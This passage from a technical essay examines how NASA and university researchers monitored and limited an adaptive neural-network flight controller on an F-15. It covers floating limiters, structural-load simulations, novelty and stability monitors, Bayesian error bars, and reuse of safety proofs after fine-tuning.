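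The combination suits an aircraft with a jammed surface, which needs large but slow corrections. Bomben and colleagues report that after the left stabilator jammed 4° from trim, the right stabilator moved from 3.4° to 6.4° to keep the nose level. The left aileron moved from 0.1° to 5.9° and the right one from 0.5° to −5.2° to stop the aircraft from rolling. A narrow fixed limit on the network's commands could block its share of such a correction, and a wide one would let a hardover through. The floating limiter allows small sudden changes, as well as large ones that build up gradually.

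The limiter passes small, fast oscillations. Under the equations, the lower limit rises immediately behind a rising command and then drifts back down slowly, so a fast swing can cover about Δ in either direction before the limiter clamps it. An oscillation within that range can continue indefinitely without starting the persistence counter. The roll oscillation that troubled pilot B with a jammed stabilator could therefore have continued without triggering the limiter if the network's commands stayed within that range.

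### Before, during and after a failure

The limiter used in flight applied these rules to the network's roll, pitch and yaw commands. Each command is an angular acceleration in deg/s², so its drift rate is in deg/s³.

No single drift rate suited the whole flight. In an undamaged aircraft the network has little to do, so a tight limiter costs almost nothing. Just after a failure the network may need to change its commands quickly, and later it may need large commands to keep flying the damaged aircraft. Larson and colleagues therefore gave the limiter three regions, one before the failure, one for a three-second transition after it, and one for the rest of the flight with the failure. They tuned the settings in a simulator to meet the pilots' acceleration limits and to keep structural loads below 80 per cent of the design limit load, the largest load that the structure should have to carry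 in service. These are the values for a stabilator jammed at trim:

| Setting | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ (deg/s²) | 200 | 52 | 0.10 |
| Drift rate before the failure (deg/s³) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Drift rate during the transition (deg/s³) | 150 | 50 | 0.03 |
| Drift rate afterwards (deg/s³) | 500 | 90 | 0.01 |
| Range limit (deg/s²) | 775 | 300 | 0.2 |
| Persistence time (s) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

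The drift rates also depended on the type and size of the failure. With the stabilator jammed 4° from trim, for instance, the roll limits could drift at 430 deg/s³ during the transition, nearly three times as fast as with the stabilator jammed at trim.

The F-15 could use such a table because its own flight computers produced the failures, so the computers already held the information about what had failed and when. That information would not be available after real damage. Suppose a surface jams while the limiter still has its settings for an undamaged aircraft, and the network correctly commands an extra 100 deg/s² in pitch. The limiter lets through 52 deg/s² and would need another 48 seconds to allow the rest, but it disengages the network after a tenth of a second. To avoid this, an aircraft in ordinary service would need either a reliable way to detect damage or the wider settings all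 the time.

When a command meets a moving limit, the limiter also signals the network to stop learning. Clamping the correction leaves the error in place, so the network would otherwise keep increasing its weights with no further effect on the control surfaces. The command would then be too large when the clamp released. Control engineers call the same problem in conventional controllers integrator wind-up. Stopping the learning gives the network a chance to recover if the command falls back before the persistence time runs out.

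The signal is useful only if the research computer still works well enough to respond to it, and a computer that has caused the hardover may not. The clamp and the disengagement don't have this weakness, because they run in the flight computers.

### What the pitch settings let through

The table can be used to calculate the effects of different faults before the limiter disengages the network. If the aircraft is undamaged, the network's pitch command is near zero, and the research computer suddenly commands the largest possible pitch-up, the limiter immediately passes 52 deg/s². The limit drifts by another 0.1 deg/s² in the 0.10 seconds before disengagement, so the aircraft receives at most 52.1 deg/s². With the drift rates for a jam at trim, the maximum is 57 deg/s² during the transition and 61 deg/s² afterwards.

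These figures assume that the command starts in the middle of the window between the two limits. Larson et al. and Bomben et al. both describe the window as sliding slowly to centre on the command. If the two limits move together, a command at the lower limit could jump by 104 deg/s² before reaching the upper one.

A rough calculation shows why 52 deg/s² for 0.10 seconds is tolerable. If the aircraft responded instantly and nothing opposed the command, it would gain a pitch rate of 5.2 deg/s. At the main test condition, Mach 0.75 at 20,000 ft, holding that rate would add about 2.2 g, slightly more than the pilots allowed. In practice, the control surfaces take time to move and the conventional controller begins to counter the rotation after disengagement, so the actual peak should be lower, as it was in the simulations.

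The limiter gives much less protection against a fault that grows slowly. In an undamaged aircraft, a pitch command that increases at 1 deg/s³ never reaches the moving limit and takes 300 seconds to reach the range limit of 300 deg/s². During that time the controller's ordinary feedback would probably cancel much of the unwanted command, so the aircraft might fly almost normally. The fault would become obvious only when the surfaces ran out of travel, or when the pilot disengaged the network and the two commands no longer cancelled.

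After a failure, the command can grow much faster without reaching a moving limit. If the stabilator jams at trim, the command could start from zero, rise at 50 deg/s³ for three seconds and then at 90 deg/s³, and reach the range limit after only 4.7 seconds. This is slower than a hardover but far too fast to ignore. The fixed flight limits might stop it first, but again only after the aircraft had responded.

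The range limit is proportionally much tighter in yaw, where a command that grows at the drift rate of an undamaged aircraft reaches it after 20 seconds. In ground simulator tests of an undamaged aircraft, the yaw command kept growing. The moving limits would not have caught such slow growth, but the range limit would have stopped it at 0.2 deg/s².

### Testing the limiter against structural loads

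A jammed tail surface can lead to an overload in one part of the aircraft's structure even at moderate acceleration, because the remaining surfaces take up unusual combinations of positions. NASA had a model, based on measurements from an earlier programme, that predicted 45 loads at 20 places on the aircraft.

The team first tried to run this model on board as a safety monitor that would check the loads directly, but it needed more memory than the flight computer had. Bomben and colleagues add that the model would not have been accurate enough anyway, since engineers had to adjust its limits after comparing its predictions with flight data. The team instead used it on the ground to decide which tests were safe to fly.

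Larson and colleagues simulated three demanding manoeuvres: full rolls with the stick halfway over, wind-up turns to 4 g, and roll reversals at 3 g. They inserted one hardover per run, half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. The timing matters because a hardover in the middle of a 4 g turn adds to loads that are already high.

They also simulated hardovers from steady, level flight with a failure already present. The canard failure in the table was at a setting of −0.5.

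| | Canard failure, no floating limiter | Canard failure, with limiter | Stabilator jammed at trim, no floating limiter | Stabilator jammed at trim, with limiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak normal acceleration | 11 g | 2.5 g | 8.5 g | 2.5 g |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 2.5 g | under 0.25 g | 1.75 g | under 0.25 g |
| Load on the forward fuselage, as a share of the design limit | over 200% | well below 80% | over 150% | well below 80% |

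Engineers usually design an aircraft's structure to survive 150 per cent of the design limit load. Without the floating limiter, either hardover could therefore have broken the forward fuselage. Errors in the load model are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The result for the full set of manoeuvres needs more caution because NASA didn't fly test conditions in which a simulated hardover produced more than 80 per cent of the design limit load. The loads in the approved conditions were therefore below that figure partly because the team had rejected the others. When engineers suspected that the pre-programmed stick movements had contributed to a load above 80 per cent, they repeated the run with stick movements recorded from a pilot, and approved the condition if the load then stayed within the threshold. Safety in conditions approved this way depended on the pilot as well as the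 limiter. The runs also tested only hardovers, not commands that grow just slowly enough to avoid the moving limits.

For the 2006 flights, Bomben and colleagues give a stricter planning limit of 70 per cent. Most of the loads they measured in flight stayed below it, but a few on the ailerons reached 84 per cent. This was relatively safe because the ailerons' structure is stronger than the actuators that move them, so an overloaded aileron moves less than the computer commands. The stabilators lack this protection and can break when overloaded.

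NASA later used fixed limits differently on an F-18. Pavlock, Larson and Less, in *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research*, describe tests, completed in January 2011, of a simpler adaptive controller with only one or two adjustable gains each for pitch and roll. The software disengaged the experiment if the aircraft left a region of flight in which, according to analysis, even a hardover at the maximum rate could not overload it. The F-15's limit on acceleration had to stop a hardover after it had begun, whereas the F-18's limits only had to keep the aircraft where a hardover would be survivable. The controller also had a floating limiter as further protection. The restriction made the tests somewhat less realistic, with pilots tracking targets in 2 g turns instead of the F-15's 3 g.

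### Disengaging a healthy network

The floating limiter sometimes disengaged a network that had no fault. In a few of the load simulations, it did so within a few time steps of being switched on, or in the middle of a manoeuvre. This happened with the largest stabilator and canard failures, when a pilot would most want the network's help. Larson and colleagues usually traced it to the pitch limits. For one of the two groups of canard failures in their table, these limits still drifted at only 1 deg/s³ after the failure, which may be part of the reason.

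The team overcame the problem by replacing the pre-programmed stick movements with recorded ones. A human pilot compensated for the reduced stability, and the network's commands changed less abruptly. The limiter stayed the same, so the improvement depends on how the pilot flies.

Pilots could also trigger the limiter, because their commands are among the network's inputs. Larson and colleagues warn that the pilot must not pull the stick back faster than the limiter's drift rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network has learned a weight of 0.5 on the pitch command, and a sudden pull raises that command by 140 deg/s². The network's output jumps by 70 deg/s². The limiter allows 52 deg/s² of this immediately and, at 90 deg/s³, needs another 0.2 seconds to allow the rest. The persistence time is only 0.10 seconds, so the limiter disengages a network that is working correctly. Before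 the failure, when the weight was close to zero, the same pull would not have triggered the limiter. An abrupt pull therefore becomes more likely to disconnect the network as it learns to use the pilot's commands more.

A longer persistence time would prevent this false alarm, but it would also let a real hardover act on the aircraft for longer. Doubling the time to 0.20 seconds would roughly double the pitch rate the aircraft gained before disengagement.

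In flight, Bomben and colleagues found no needless disengagements with normal piloting, but a few when pilots flew aggressively. They conclude that the limiter worked well. That is a fair judgement for a research aircraft, since the pilots knew about the limiter and could fly gently. A pilot in an emergency may have to fly aggressively, and the flights don't show how often the limiter would then disengage the network.

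NASA took precautions against the network disengaging unexpectedly. In the formation tests, pilots flew two ship widths from the other aircraft, further than usual, in case the network disengaged and the aircraft lurched. Before the handling tests, they deliberately disengaged the network during 3 g turns, rolls and rolling reversals, and the jolts were mild. NASA ruled out jams of more than 4° from trim because a sudden return to the conventional controller would have been too violent.

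In the West Virginia simulations, returning to nominal mode disconnected the network and also removed the simulated failure by freeing the jammed surface, whether the pilot or the monitor triggered the return. The conventional controller then took over a healthy aircraft. This was a sensible precaution for research flights, but it made disengagement look safer than it would be after real damage, when the conventional controller would have to fly the aircraft with the surface still jammed.

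## Monitors that watch the F-15 network learn

The floating limiter checks only the network's commands, so it cannot tell a network that is adapting to damage, and should stay connected, from one that has failed. Jacklin points out that a controller that can quickly correct for damage can also make a healthy aircraft unflyable if its software malfunctions.

Two research groups therefore built monitors that use more than the network's output. Researchers at West Virginia University developed a novelty detector, which checks the network's input data, and an online stability monitor, which checks whether the learning settles. They designed both for the dynamic cell structure, the network that learned in 2003 without influencing the flight. NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Confidence Tool, which estimates how uncertain the output is, and applied it to the later sigma-pi network. All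 the test results below come from F-15 simulations.

### A boundary around normal data

In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues use support vector data description. This method needs examples only of normal flight, which helps because nobody can collect examples of every possible failure. Each example is a frame of seven numbers. Four are sensor readings, including the Mach number, angle of attack and altitude. The other three are differences between the derivatives estimated in flight and those from the frozen network.

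The method treats each frame as a point in seven-dimensional space and finds the smallest sphere that contains all the normal points. If the sphere has centre a and radius R, the task is to

minimise R², subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² for every normal point xᵢ

The solution gives each point a non-negative weight αᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and the centre is the weighted average of the points. Points inside the sphere have a weight of zero, so only those on its surface, called support objects, determine where it lies. For the numbers 1, 2 and 4, the "sphere" is the interval from 1 to 4, with its centre at 2.5 and a radius of 1.5. The points 1 and 4 each have a weight of ½, and deleting the 2 would not change the interval. A new value z passes if (z − 2.5)² ≤ 2.25. A faulty reading of 10 in the training data would move the centre to 5.5 and triple the radius, so the data have to be clean.

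A plain sphere is often too generous. Suppose normal values cluster around 0 and 10. The smallest interval that contains both clusters also contains 5, which never occurs in normal flight. Liu and colleagues avoid this with a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²)

The kernel replaces the ordinary products of coordinates in the calculation. This is equivalent to moving the points into a different space and fitting the sphere there, and in the original space its surface can curve around the data or split into separate pieces. A new point z passes if its squared distance from the centre is small enough:

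1 − 2 Σ αᵢK(z, xᵢ) + Σ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ R²

For the two normal values 0 and 10, with s = 2, both weights are ½ and the last sum is 0.5. The left side is then 1.5 − K(z, 0) − K(z, 10), which equals 0.5 at each normal value and almost 1.5 at z = 5. With a limit of 0.5, only those two values would pass. With a limit of 0.9, any value within about 1.4 of 0 or 10 passes, and 5 still fails. With a limit above 1.5, every value would pass. Liu and colleagues note that a larger limit detects fewer outliers, and that engineers have to test the limit for each kind of data.

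The researchers fitted the boundary to 800 frames from 40 seconds of simulated normal flight. They tested it on two runs of 200 frames, about 10 seconds each, with a failure at frame 100. In one run the left stabilator jammed at +3°, and in the other the right aileron lost half its surface. The detector's novelty measure, which depends on the distance from the boundary, reached its highest values after frame 100 in both runs. The damaged aileron produced points further outside the boundary than the jammed stabilator, as expected from more serious damage.

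Forty seconds of one flight cannot include every normal manoeuvre, so a hard turn in an undamaged aircraft might also lie outside the boundary. Liu and colleagues do not report how many false alarms the detector would raise over varied flying. The detector might respond more slowly in a real aircraft, because three of the seven numbers depend on derivatives estimated in flight. In one manoeuvre during the 2003 flights, the first valid estimate took about 4 seconds.

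Fitting the boundary is slow when there are many points, because the computing time grows with the cube of their number, n. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, reduced the growth from n³ to n^(3/2) log n by splitting the data, a strategy called "decompose and combine". For example, fitting 800 points at once takes about 800³ = 512 million steps, but fitting eight groups of 100 takes about 8 × 100³ = 8 million, plus the work of combining the results. The saving matters most if the aircraft has to refit the boundary in flight. Checking a new frame against an existing boundary only requires computing its similarity to each support object.

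### What to do with novel data

Liu and colleagues propose using the detector to filter the data that enter the network. But data from a damaged aircraft are novel, and the network has to learn from them. If the filter blocks everything outside the boundary, the network can never adapt to damage.

*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (Liu, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) therefore separates brief disturbances from failures by how long the novelty lasts and how large it is. If the filter admitted novel data only after 10 consecutive novel frames (an invented figure), then at 20 frames a second it would block any disturbance shorter than half a second, but it would also delay learning by half a second after real damage. A large novelty could justify a shorter wait, although a bad sensor reading can also produce a large novelty.

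Duration does not distinguish damage from a lasting sensor fault. If the angle-of-attack sensor sticks at a wrong value, the data stay novel, the filter lets them through, and the network learns a correction for damage that does not exist. The detector can also miss a failure inside the network, because in the tests its seven numbers did not include the network's output. They described the flight condition and the derivative errors that the network was supposed to learn. If a computer fault corrupts the output, these numbers stay normal until the aircraft's motion takes them outside the boundary.

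The detector therefore responds only once a fault has changed the data. It could still signal real damage to the floating limiter, which requires that signal before it loosens its limits. But a sensor fault could also trigger the detector, and the limits would then loosen just as the network began to learn from false data.

### Whether the learning settles

The stability monitor tracks the network's internal state. A dynamic cell structure contains nodes that each represent typical data. Under Kohonen's rule, the nearest node and its neighbours move towards each new data point. The competitive Hebbian rule strengthens the link between the two nodes closest to that point. If learning succeeds, the arrangement of the nodes comes to match that of the data.

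Liu and colleagues calculate four numbers from distances within the network and within the data, each reflecting a different aspect of the two rules. They call these numbers Lyapunov-like functions. Like a true Lyapunov function, the numbers fall as the network settles, but only while the data stay the same. They can jump when new data change the solution the network is moving towards.

A network with a single node illustrates what we can learn from such a number. Let V be the squared distance between the node and the data. Both start at 2, so V is zero. Then the data jump to 5, and V rises to 9. In a healthy network, each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, which multiplies V by 0.81. The table uses invented figures to compare this with several faults.

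| Situation | V at the change | After 10 updates | After 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged aircraft, healthy network | 9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Faulty sensor, healthy network | 9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Damaged aircraft, learning has stopped | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Damaged aircraft, each update overshoots by 110% of the gap | 9 | 61 | 407 |
| Healthy aircraft, network's output corrupted after the node | 0 | 0 | 0 |

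The first four rows are identical at the moment of the change, so the initial rise shows only that the data no longer match the node, not that the network is unstable. The monitor needs later values to distinguish healthy learning from learning that has stopped or is diverging. Even then, the first two rows remain identical, because the node moves towards false data just as it does towards true data. In the last row, V stays at zero because its calculation does not use the output.

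In the F-15 simulations, the four monitors showed no large spikes before frame 100, when all the failures occurred, and then they spiked. Their values approached zero within about 50 frames (2.5 seconds) with the jammed stabilator and took longer with the damaged aileron. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network had accommodated the failure once the values approached zero. More precisely, the network had learned to represent the new data. How well the aircraft then flew would depend on the accuracy of the data and on how the controller used the network's corrections.

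The researchers reasonably warn that confidence in the output falls drastically during the spike. But an automatic monitor should not disconnect the network at every spike, because that would remove it in the first seconds after damage, before it had a chance to adapt. A better rule would allow a spike but respond if the values failed to fall.

### How long to wait for the learning to settle

A rule of this kind needs a time limit. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, developed a method to predict how many learning cycles the network needs to return to a stable state from the size of the disturbance. In the one-node example, V falls from 9 to below 0.09 after 22 updates. If the data jump twice as far, V starts at 36 and needs 29 updates to fall below the same value. A monitor could allow some extra time for noise beyond the predicted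 number of updates and raise an alarm if V was still high. It would then detect when the network fails to learn without raising an alarm at every jump in the data.

These calculations assume that the data stop changing after the jump. Yerramalla proved that several kinds of network, including the dynamic cell structure and the sigma-pi network, converge within a bounded time when they learn from unchanging data. He developed the online monitors for data that change over time, where those proofs do not apply.

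Changing data can keep V high even when the network works well. Suppose the data in the example move by 0.1 before every update, perhaps because the aircraft is steadily slowing down. The node closes a tenth of the gap at each update, so the gap settles at 1 and V stays at 1. A limit of 0.09 would produce a permanent false alarm, while a much higher limit might miss a small failure. Yerramalla examined this trade-off with ROC curves, which plot the share of real instabilities a monitor detects against its rate of false alarms as the limit varies.

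Yerramalla sensibly calls stability a "heuristic measure of correctness". A network that settles on a wrong answer is still stable, and one that is adapting to a rapidly changing aircraft may look unstable for a while even though its answers are useful.

### The validity index and combined monitors

The stability monitors suit a network that learns from one new data point in every control cycle. The dynamic cell structure can also store data in a buffer and learn from it in batches. Liu, Cukic and colleagues found that the stability monitors are not effective for batch learning, because they are designed to capture rapid changes from one cycle to the next. The researchers instead use a validity index, which measures how much each output can be trusted.

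Liu calculates the index from statistics that the network collects as it learns. In the F-15 experiments, the index indicated a poor fit in regions where the network had few data or had not learned enough. A simplified index might divide the typical error near a node by the square root of the number of data points there. If the typical error is 0.2, the index is 0.1 with 4 points and 0.02 with 100, so the network's output deserves more trust near the node with 100 points.

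This simplified index would mislead the controller if the 100 points came from before the damage, because the node's long record of small errors would describe the undamaged aircraft. Before a fault, the index could warn that the network had learned little about some part of the flight envelope. After a fault, its response would depend on how quickly new errors entered the statistics.

Researchers at West Virginia University also tried two methods of combining the outputs of several stability monitors into one measure of confidence. One was a fuzzy inference system, which applies rules to approximate categories such as "high" and "falling". The other used Dempster-Shafer theory, in which evidence can partly support a conclusion and leave the rest undecided. In an invented example, two monitors each give 0.6 support to the conclusion that the network is learning properly and leave 0.4 undecided.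 Under the theory's basic rule, their combined support is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84.

That increase is justified only if the monitors provide independent evidence. If the second monitor almost duplicates the first, the support should stay near 0.6. The four Lyapunov-like functions all measure the same network as it learns from the same data, so a sensor fault could distort all of them at once, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

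Combining the stability monitor with the novelty detector is more useful, because they measure different things. If the data become novel and V rises and then falls, the aircraft or a sensor has probably changed and the network has adapted. If V keeps rising while the data stay normal, the network is the more likely cause. With these tools, this is probably the best way to distinguish damage from a failing network, though it cannot distinguish damage from a lasting sensor fault. Liu, Cukic and colleagues likewise argue that no single aspect of an adaptive system is likely to reliably indicate correct operation.

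### Error bars on the network's output

The Confidence Tool estimates a range around the network's output. Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, describe it as the range that contains the true value with 95 per cent probability. The tool is Bayesian, meaning it treats the right weights as unknown and uses data to work out how probable different weights are.

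Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, give the underlying formula. It is simplest for a network whose output is a weighted sum, WᵀB, such as the one that NASA flew in 2006. Here B is the list of inputs and W is the list of weights. Suppose that the right output in past example n was tₙ, that measurements of it have noise with variance σ², and that large weights are less probable than small ones before any data arrive. The probability of a set of weights is then proportional to exp(−E), where

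E(W) = Σ(tₙ − WᵀBₙ)²/2σ² + αWᵀW/2

The first term penalises weights that fit the data badly. The second penalises large weights, with a strength α. Since E is quadratic in the weights, it has the shape of a bowl. If Ŵ is the lowest point,

E(W) = E(Ŵ) + ½(W − Ŵ)ᵀA(W − Ŵ)

where A = αI + ΣBₙBₙᵀ/σ² describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction, and I is the identity matrix. This makes exp(−E) a normal distribution around Ŵ, with a covariance of A⁻¹. Steep sides mean that the data determine the weights precisely.

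An error W − Ŵ in the weights changes the output by Bᵀ(W − Ŵ), so the variance from uncertain weights is BᵀA⁻¹B. Adding the measurement noise gives

variance of the output = BᵀA⁻¹B + σ²

The 95 per cent error bars extend 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the output. For a network with several layers, the designer can replace B with g, the list of rates at which the output changes with each weight. The formula is then approximate because it treats the network as a weighted sum near its current weights.

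In an invented example with one input that always equals 1, and with α = 1 and σ = 0.1, the error bars are ±1.97 before any data arrive. They shrink to ±0.28 after one data point and to ±0.20 after 100, which is almost entirely measurement noise. Williams and colleagues prove more generally that at any data point, the variance from uncertain weights is less than the noise variance, even if that is the only data point in the region.

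### An unexplored turn

Error bars can reveal a latent fault even when tracking errors are small. In the earlier two-input example, the wrong weights of 0.5 and 0.5 went unnoticed in level flight, where both inputs equalled 1. After 100 examples of level flight, with the same α and σ as before, the error bars there are ±0.20. They widen to ±2.78 if a turn raises the second input to 3, because level flight gave no information about the separate effects of the two inputs.

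The wrong weights then make the output too large by 1, which is well inside the error bars. A monitor could calculate the error bars for a turn before the pilot starts it and warn that the network has not yet learned enough. This warning would indicate missing information, not a particular fault.

### From a fixed data set to learning in flight

Engineers can calculate A once for a pre-trained network, because its training data and weights stay the same. While a network is learning, the tool has to recalculate the uncertainty as data arrive. Gupta and Schumann do this using the history of the training data and the current weights. According to Jacklin and colleagues, the tool has two tuning parameters, which engineers set from preliminary information about process noise (random changes in the system) and measurement noise.

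One standard way to use these two kinds of noise is to increase the uncertainty a little before each reading, in case the aircraft has changed, and reduce it when the reading arrives. Older readings then count for less. In the one-weight example, if the variance of the weight grows by 0.0001 before every reading, it levels off at about 0.001 instead of falling towards zero. The error bars stay at about ±0.21, and the estimate depends mostly on the last ten or so readings.

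The method still has a serious weakness, which is that wrong predictions do not widen the error bars if the inputs and noise settings stay the same. Neither A nor the variance formula contains the right outputs tₙ, and Williams and colleagues point out that the error bars for a weighted sum do not depend on them. This is convenient in flight, where no sensor measures the right correction.

Suppose damage changes the correct weight from 1 to 3. With each reading, the estimated weight moves about a tenth of the remaining distance towards 3. Ignoring random noise, the true output is outside the error bars for the first 22 readings, but the bars stay the same width. The 95 per cent probability is wrong during this period because the formula assumes that the aircraft has barely changed between the old and new readings.

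The error bars can widen after damage if the inputs change. The F-15's pitch network received the pitch error and the accumulated pitch error as inputs, and both tend to grow when something breaks. In a simpler network with one input, again with α = 1 and σ = 0.1, suppose the input has been 0.01 in each of 100 readings and suddenly becomes 1. The error bars widen from ±0.20 to ±1.40, then narrow to about ±0.21 after ten readings at the new value. The same would happen if the new readings came from a faulty sensor, because the formula accounts for the amount of information but not its accuracy.

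### The simulated failures

Gupta and Schumann ran three simulations on a model of the F-15, each with a pilot command at 1.5 seconds. In the first, the aircraft was undamaged, the network made only a small correction, and the error bars widened briefly. In the other two, a control surface also jammed at 1.5 seconds, at a different angle each time. The network made larger corrections and its error bars were much wider.

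The undamaged run shows that the pilot's command alone did not cause the wide error bars. The second jam brought the aircraft close to its stability limit. The network's output had large waves, and confidence was the lowest of the three runs. Gupta and Schumann take both as clear signs of the danger. But a single run near the limit does not show how wide the error bars can become before a pilot should disconnect the network.

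Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a canard failure at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 ft. Around the time of the failure, the pilot moved the stick one way and then the other several times, which made the failure's effects apparent and caused the network to learn. The error bars widened substantially, then became much narrower during later stick movements. The failure might have stayed hidden longer if the pilot had not moved the stick, so the tool's response depended partly on how the pilot flew.

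Narrow error bars also do not guarantee good handling. In separate simulations, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues fitted a simple model to the aircraft's pitch response. With the aircraft damaged and the network fully trained, the model's damping was 0.63, compared with 1.1 for the undamaged aircraft, and its time delay rose from 0.005 to 0.026 seconds. In another test, with the most negative canard setting, the network noticeably reduced the initial jolt, but the response to stick movements just afterwards was the same with the network on or off.

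The simulations also do not measure how often the true value lay inside the error bars. Papadopoulos, Edwards and Murray (2000) tested this for networks frozen after training in *Confidence Estimation Methods for Neural Networks*. They used three artificial problems, each with 120 training examples and 10,000 test examples, and a real problem in which the network predicted how much paper would curl. When data were scarce in the noisiest region, an approximate Bayesian method came closer to the intended 95 per cent coverage than a simpler method.

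Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that this percentage does not measure whether the error bars are right in each individual region. This matters even more for an aircraft, because the error bars could fail just after damage, when the pilot most needs them. A ten-minute flight at 20 readings a second contains 12,000 readings. If the error bars fail only during the 22 readings after damage, as in the invented example, they are still right 99.8 per cent of the time.

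### Local and global solutions

Jacklin and colleagues also fault the Confidence Tool for being unable to tell a local solution from the global one. The global solution is the set of weights with the smallest possible error, while a local solution has a smaller error than all nearby weights but a larger error than some distant ones. The usual learning rules reduce the error step by step from their starting point, so they can stop at a local solution that isn't the global one.

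An error function with one weight shows why the error bars do not reveal this:

E(w) = 100(w² − 1)² + 20w + 21

The curve of E against the weight w has two valleys, a lower one at w = −1.02, where E is 0.8, and a higher one at w = 0.97, where E is 40.7. If E has the same meaning as in the Bayesian formula, the first weight is vastly more probable. But the formula uses only the curvature at the weight the network has reached, which is 858 in the first valley and 738 in the second. The resulting error bars on the weight are ±0.067 and ±0.072, so a network in the higher valley would appear almost as certain as one in the lower valley.

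The tool could also check the size of the error. In this example, an error of 40.7 is suspiciously high if engineers know that 0.8 is possible. After unforeseen damage, they do not know the smallest possible error, because even the best weights may leave a large error.

For fixed data, this weakness does not apply to a network whose output is a weighted sum, such as the 2006 flight network, because its error function is a single bowl. The bowl can be nearly flat in one direction, as in the two-input example, where many combinations of weights fit level flight equally well. Error bars reveal that problem because they widen for inputs that would distinguish the combinations. Networks with several layers can have separate valleys in their error functions, so the criticism applies fully to them.

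Jacklin and colleagues describe a method that tries to establish a global solution for pre-trained networks. It extracts "if-then" rules from the training data, and engineers then check whether data collected in service still fit the rules. Jacklin and colleagues say the method is not useful for a network that learns during operation and must respond to new conditions.

### What happens after a warning

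Jacklin and colleagues suggest that the Confidence Tool could start and stop the network's learning. Stopping whenever the error bars became wide would be a mistake, because they can widen just after damage, when the network needs to learn. Stopping when they became narrow would keep the network from learning noise, but learning would need another signal to restart if a new fault did not widen them. The tool might also guarantee an upper limit on the network's error, though Jacklin and colleagues say it would have to be modified to do so.

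*Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, describes an interface that would pass information about handling from the monitoring tools to a "flight control planner", which on the F-15 is the pilot. This may help the pilot decide whether to trust the network for the rest of the flight. Relying on the pilot is too slow for a hardover, which the floating limiter has to stop within a fraction of a second.

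The error bars may not reveal a hardover, because for a weighted sum their formula contains the inputs but not the weights. If a computer fault changes a weight from 1 to 10, the output becomes ten times as large while the error bars initially keep the same width. The floating limiter can stop the sudden command, and the Confidence Tool can show that a steady network has had little relevant data.

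### Learning pilots and newer error ranges

The pilot is also learning, which complicates all these measurements. The researchers He, Lee and Davies, who worked on Bayesian methods for validating such controllers, warn that the pilot and the control system can adapt to each other in harmful ways. A monitor might then show the network settling normally while the pilot learns movements that make the combined system worse.

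*A Systems Theoretic Framework for Online Machine Learning with an Empirical Application* (2025), a Virginia Tech dissertation, says that researchers have studied online learning widely in theory, but that "little to no frameworks exist" for designing and applying systems that learn in operation. It proposes a framework that treats online learning itself as a system and does not depend on a particular learning method.

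Newer methods, such as the conformal prediction in *Neural Barriers*, can also base an uncertainty range on recent errors, which the Bayesian formula ignores. In a simplified version, the range is just wide enough to contain 95 of the last 100 errors. If damage makes every new error large, the range can exclude the first five, but the sixth forces it to widen. At 20 readings a second, that happens 0.3 seconds after the errors begin, even if the inputs look familiar. The wider range does not identify the cause, because damage, a faulty sensor and a corrupted network can all produce the same errors.

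## Checking a network again after its weights change

Engineers update many networks from time to time by collecting new data, retraining the network, and installing the new weights. The weights are frozen between updates, so the methods for frozen networks apply, but engineers must repeat the checks whenever the weights change. If the new weights take effect at once, a slow check leaves an unverified network in control. Keeping the old version in control until the check finishes avoids this, and a slow check then only delays the benefit of the update.

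### What survives of an old proof

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, studied how to reuse a safety proof after fine-tuning, which is further training in small steps from the existing weights. The proof shows that for every input in a chosen region, the network's output lies in a safe range. It leaves behind a box for each layer, meaning a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. After fine-tuning, the proof still holds if:

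- the new first layer sends every permitted input into the old first box;
- each new middle layer sends the old box before it into its own old box;
- the new last layer sends the box before it into the safe range.

Each condition involves only one layer, so separate processors can check them all at the same time.

Suppose the first layer is the single neuron from the cruise control section, with weights (2, −1) and an output between 1 and 4. A second layer multiplies this output by 1.5, and the result must stay below 8. The engineers stored a wider range for the first layer, 0 to 5, which is still safe because 1.5 × 5 = 7.5. Fine-tuning then changes the first layer's weights to (2.2, −1.1) and the second layer's weight to 1.55. The first layer now produces 1.1 to 4.4, which is inside the stored range, and 1.55 × 5 = 7.75 is below 8, so the old proof still holds.

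If the engineers had stored the exact range of 1 to 4, the first condition would have failed even though the new network is safe. When a condition fails, Cheng and Yan compute a new box for that layer and carry it through the following layers until it fits inside a later layer's old box or the safe range. Here the new range gives a final output of at most 6.82, which repairs the proof. In the worst case the new boxes never fit, and engineers have to verify the whole network again.

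Boxes from an earlier check are often larger than necessary because interval arithmetic overestimates the range of each neuron. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, it gives a neuron an upper bound of 12. When they enlarge the input region slightly, an exact solver finds that the neuron reaches at most 6.2, so the old bound still holds.

Cheng and Yan tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car whose network looks at a camera image and picks the point to steer towards. Verification tools could not handle the whole network, so they verified only the layers after the convolutional (image-processing) ones and kept the convolutional weights fixed. For four rounds of fine-tuning, the new check took 37.5, 4.2, 4.7 and 8.5 per cent of the original time. (Their headline figure of 0.16 per cent is for a larger input region with unchanged weights.) These percentages count only the slowest of the parallel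 checks, so the saving in total computation is smaller. They give no absolute times.

### Verifying a network while it learns

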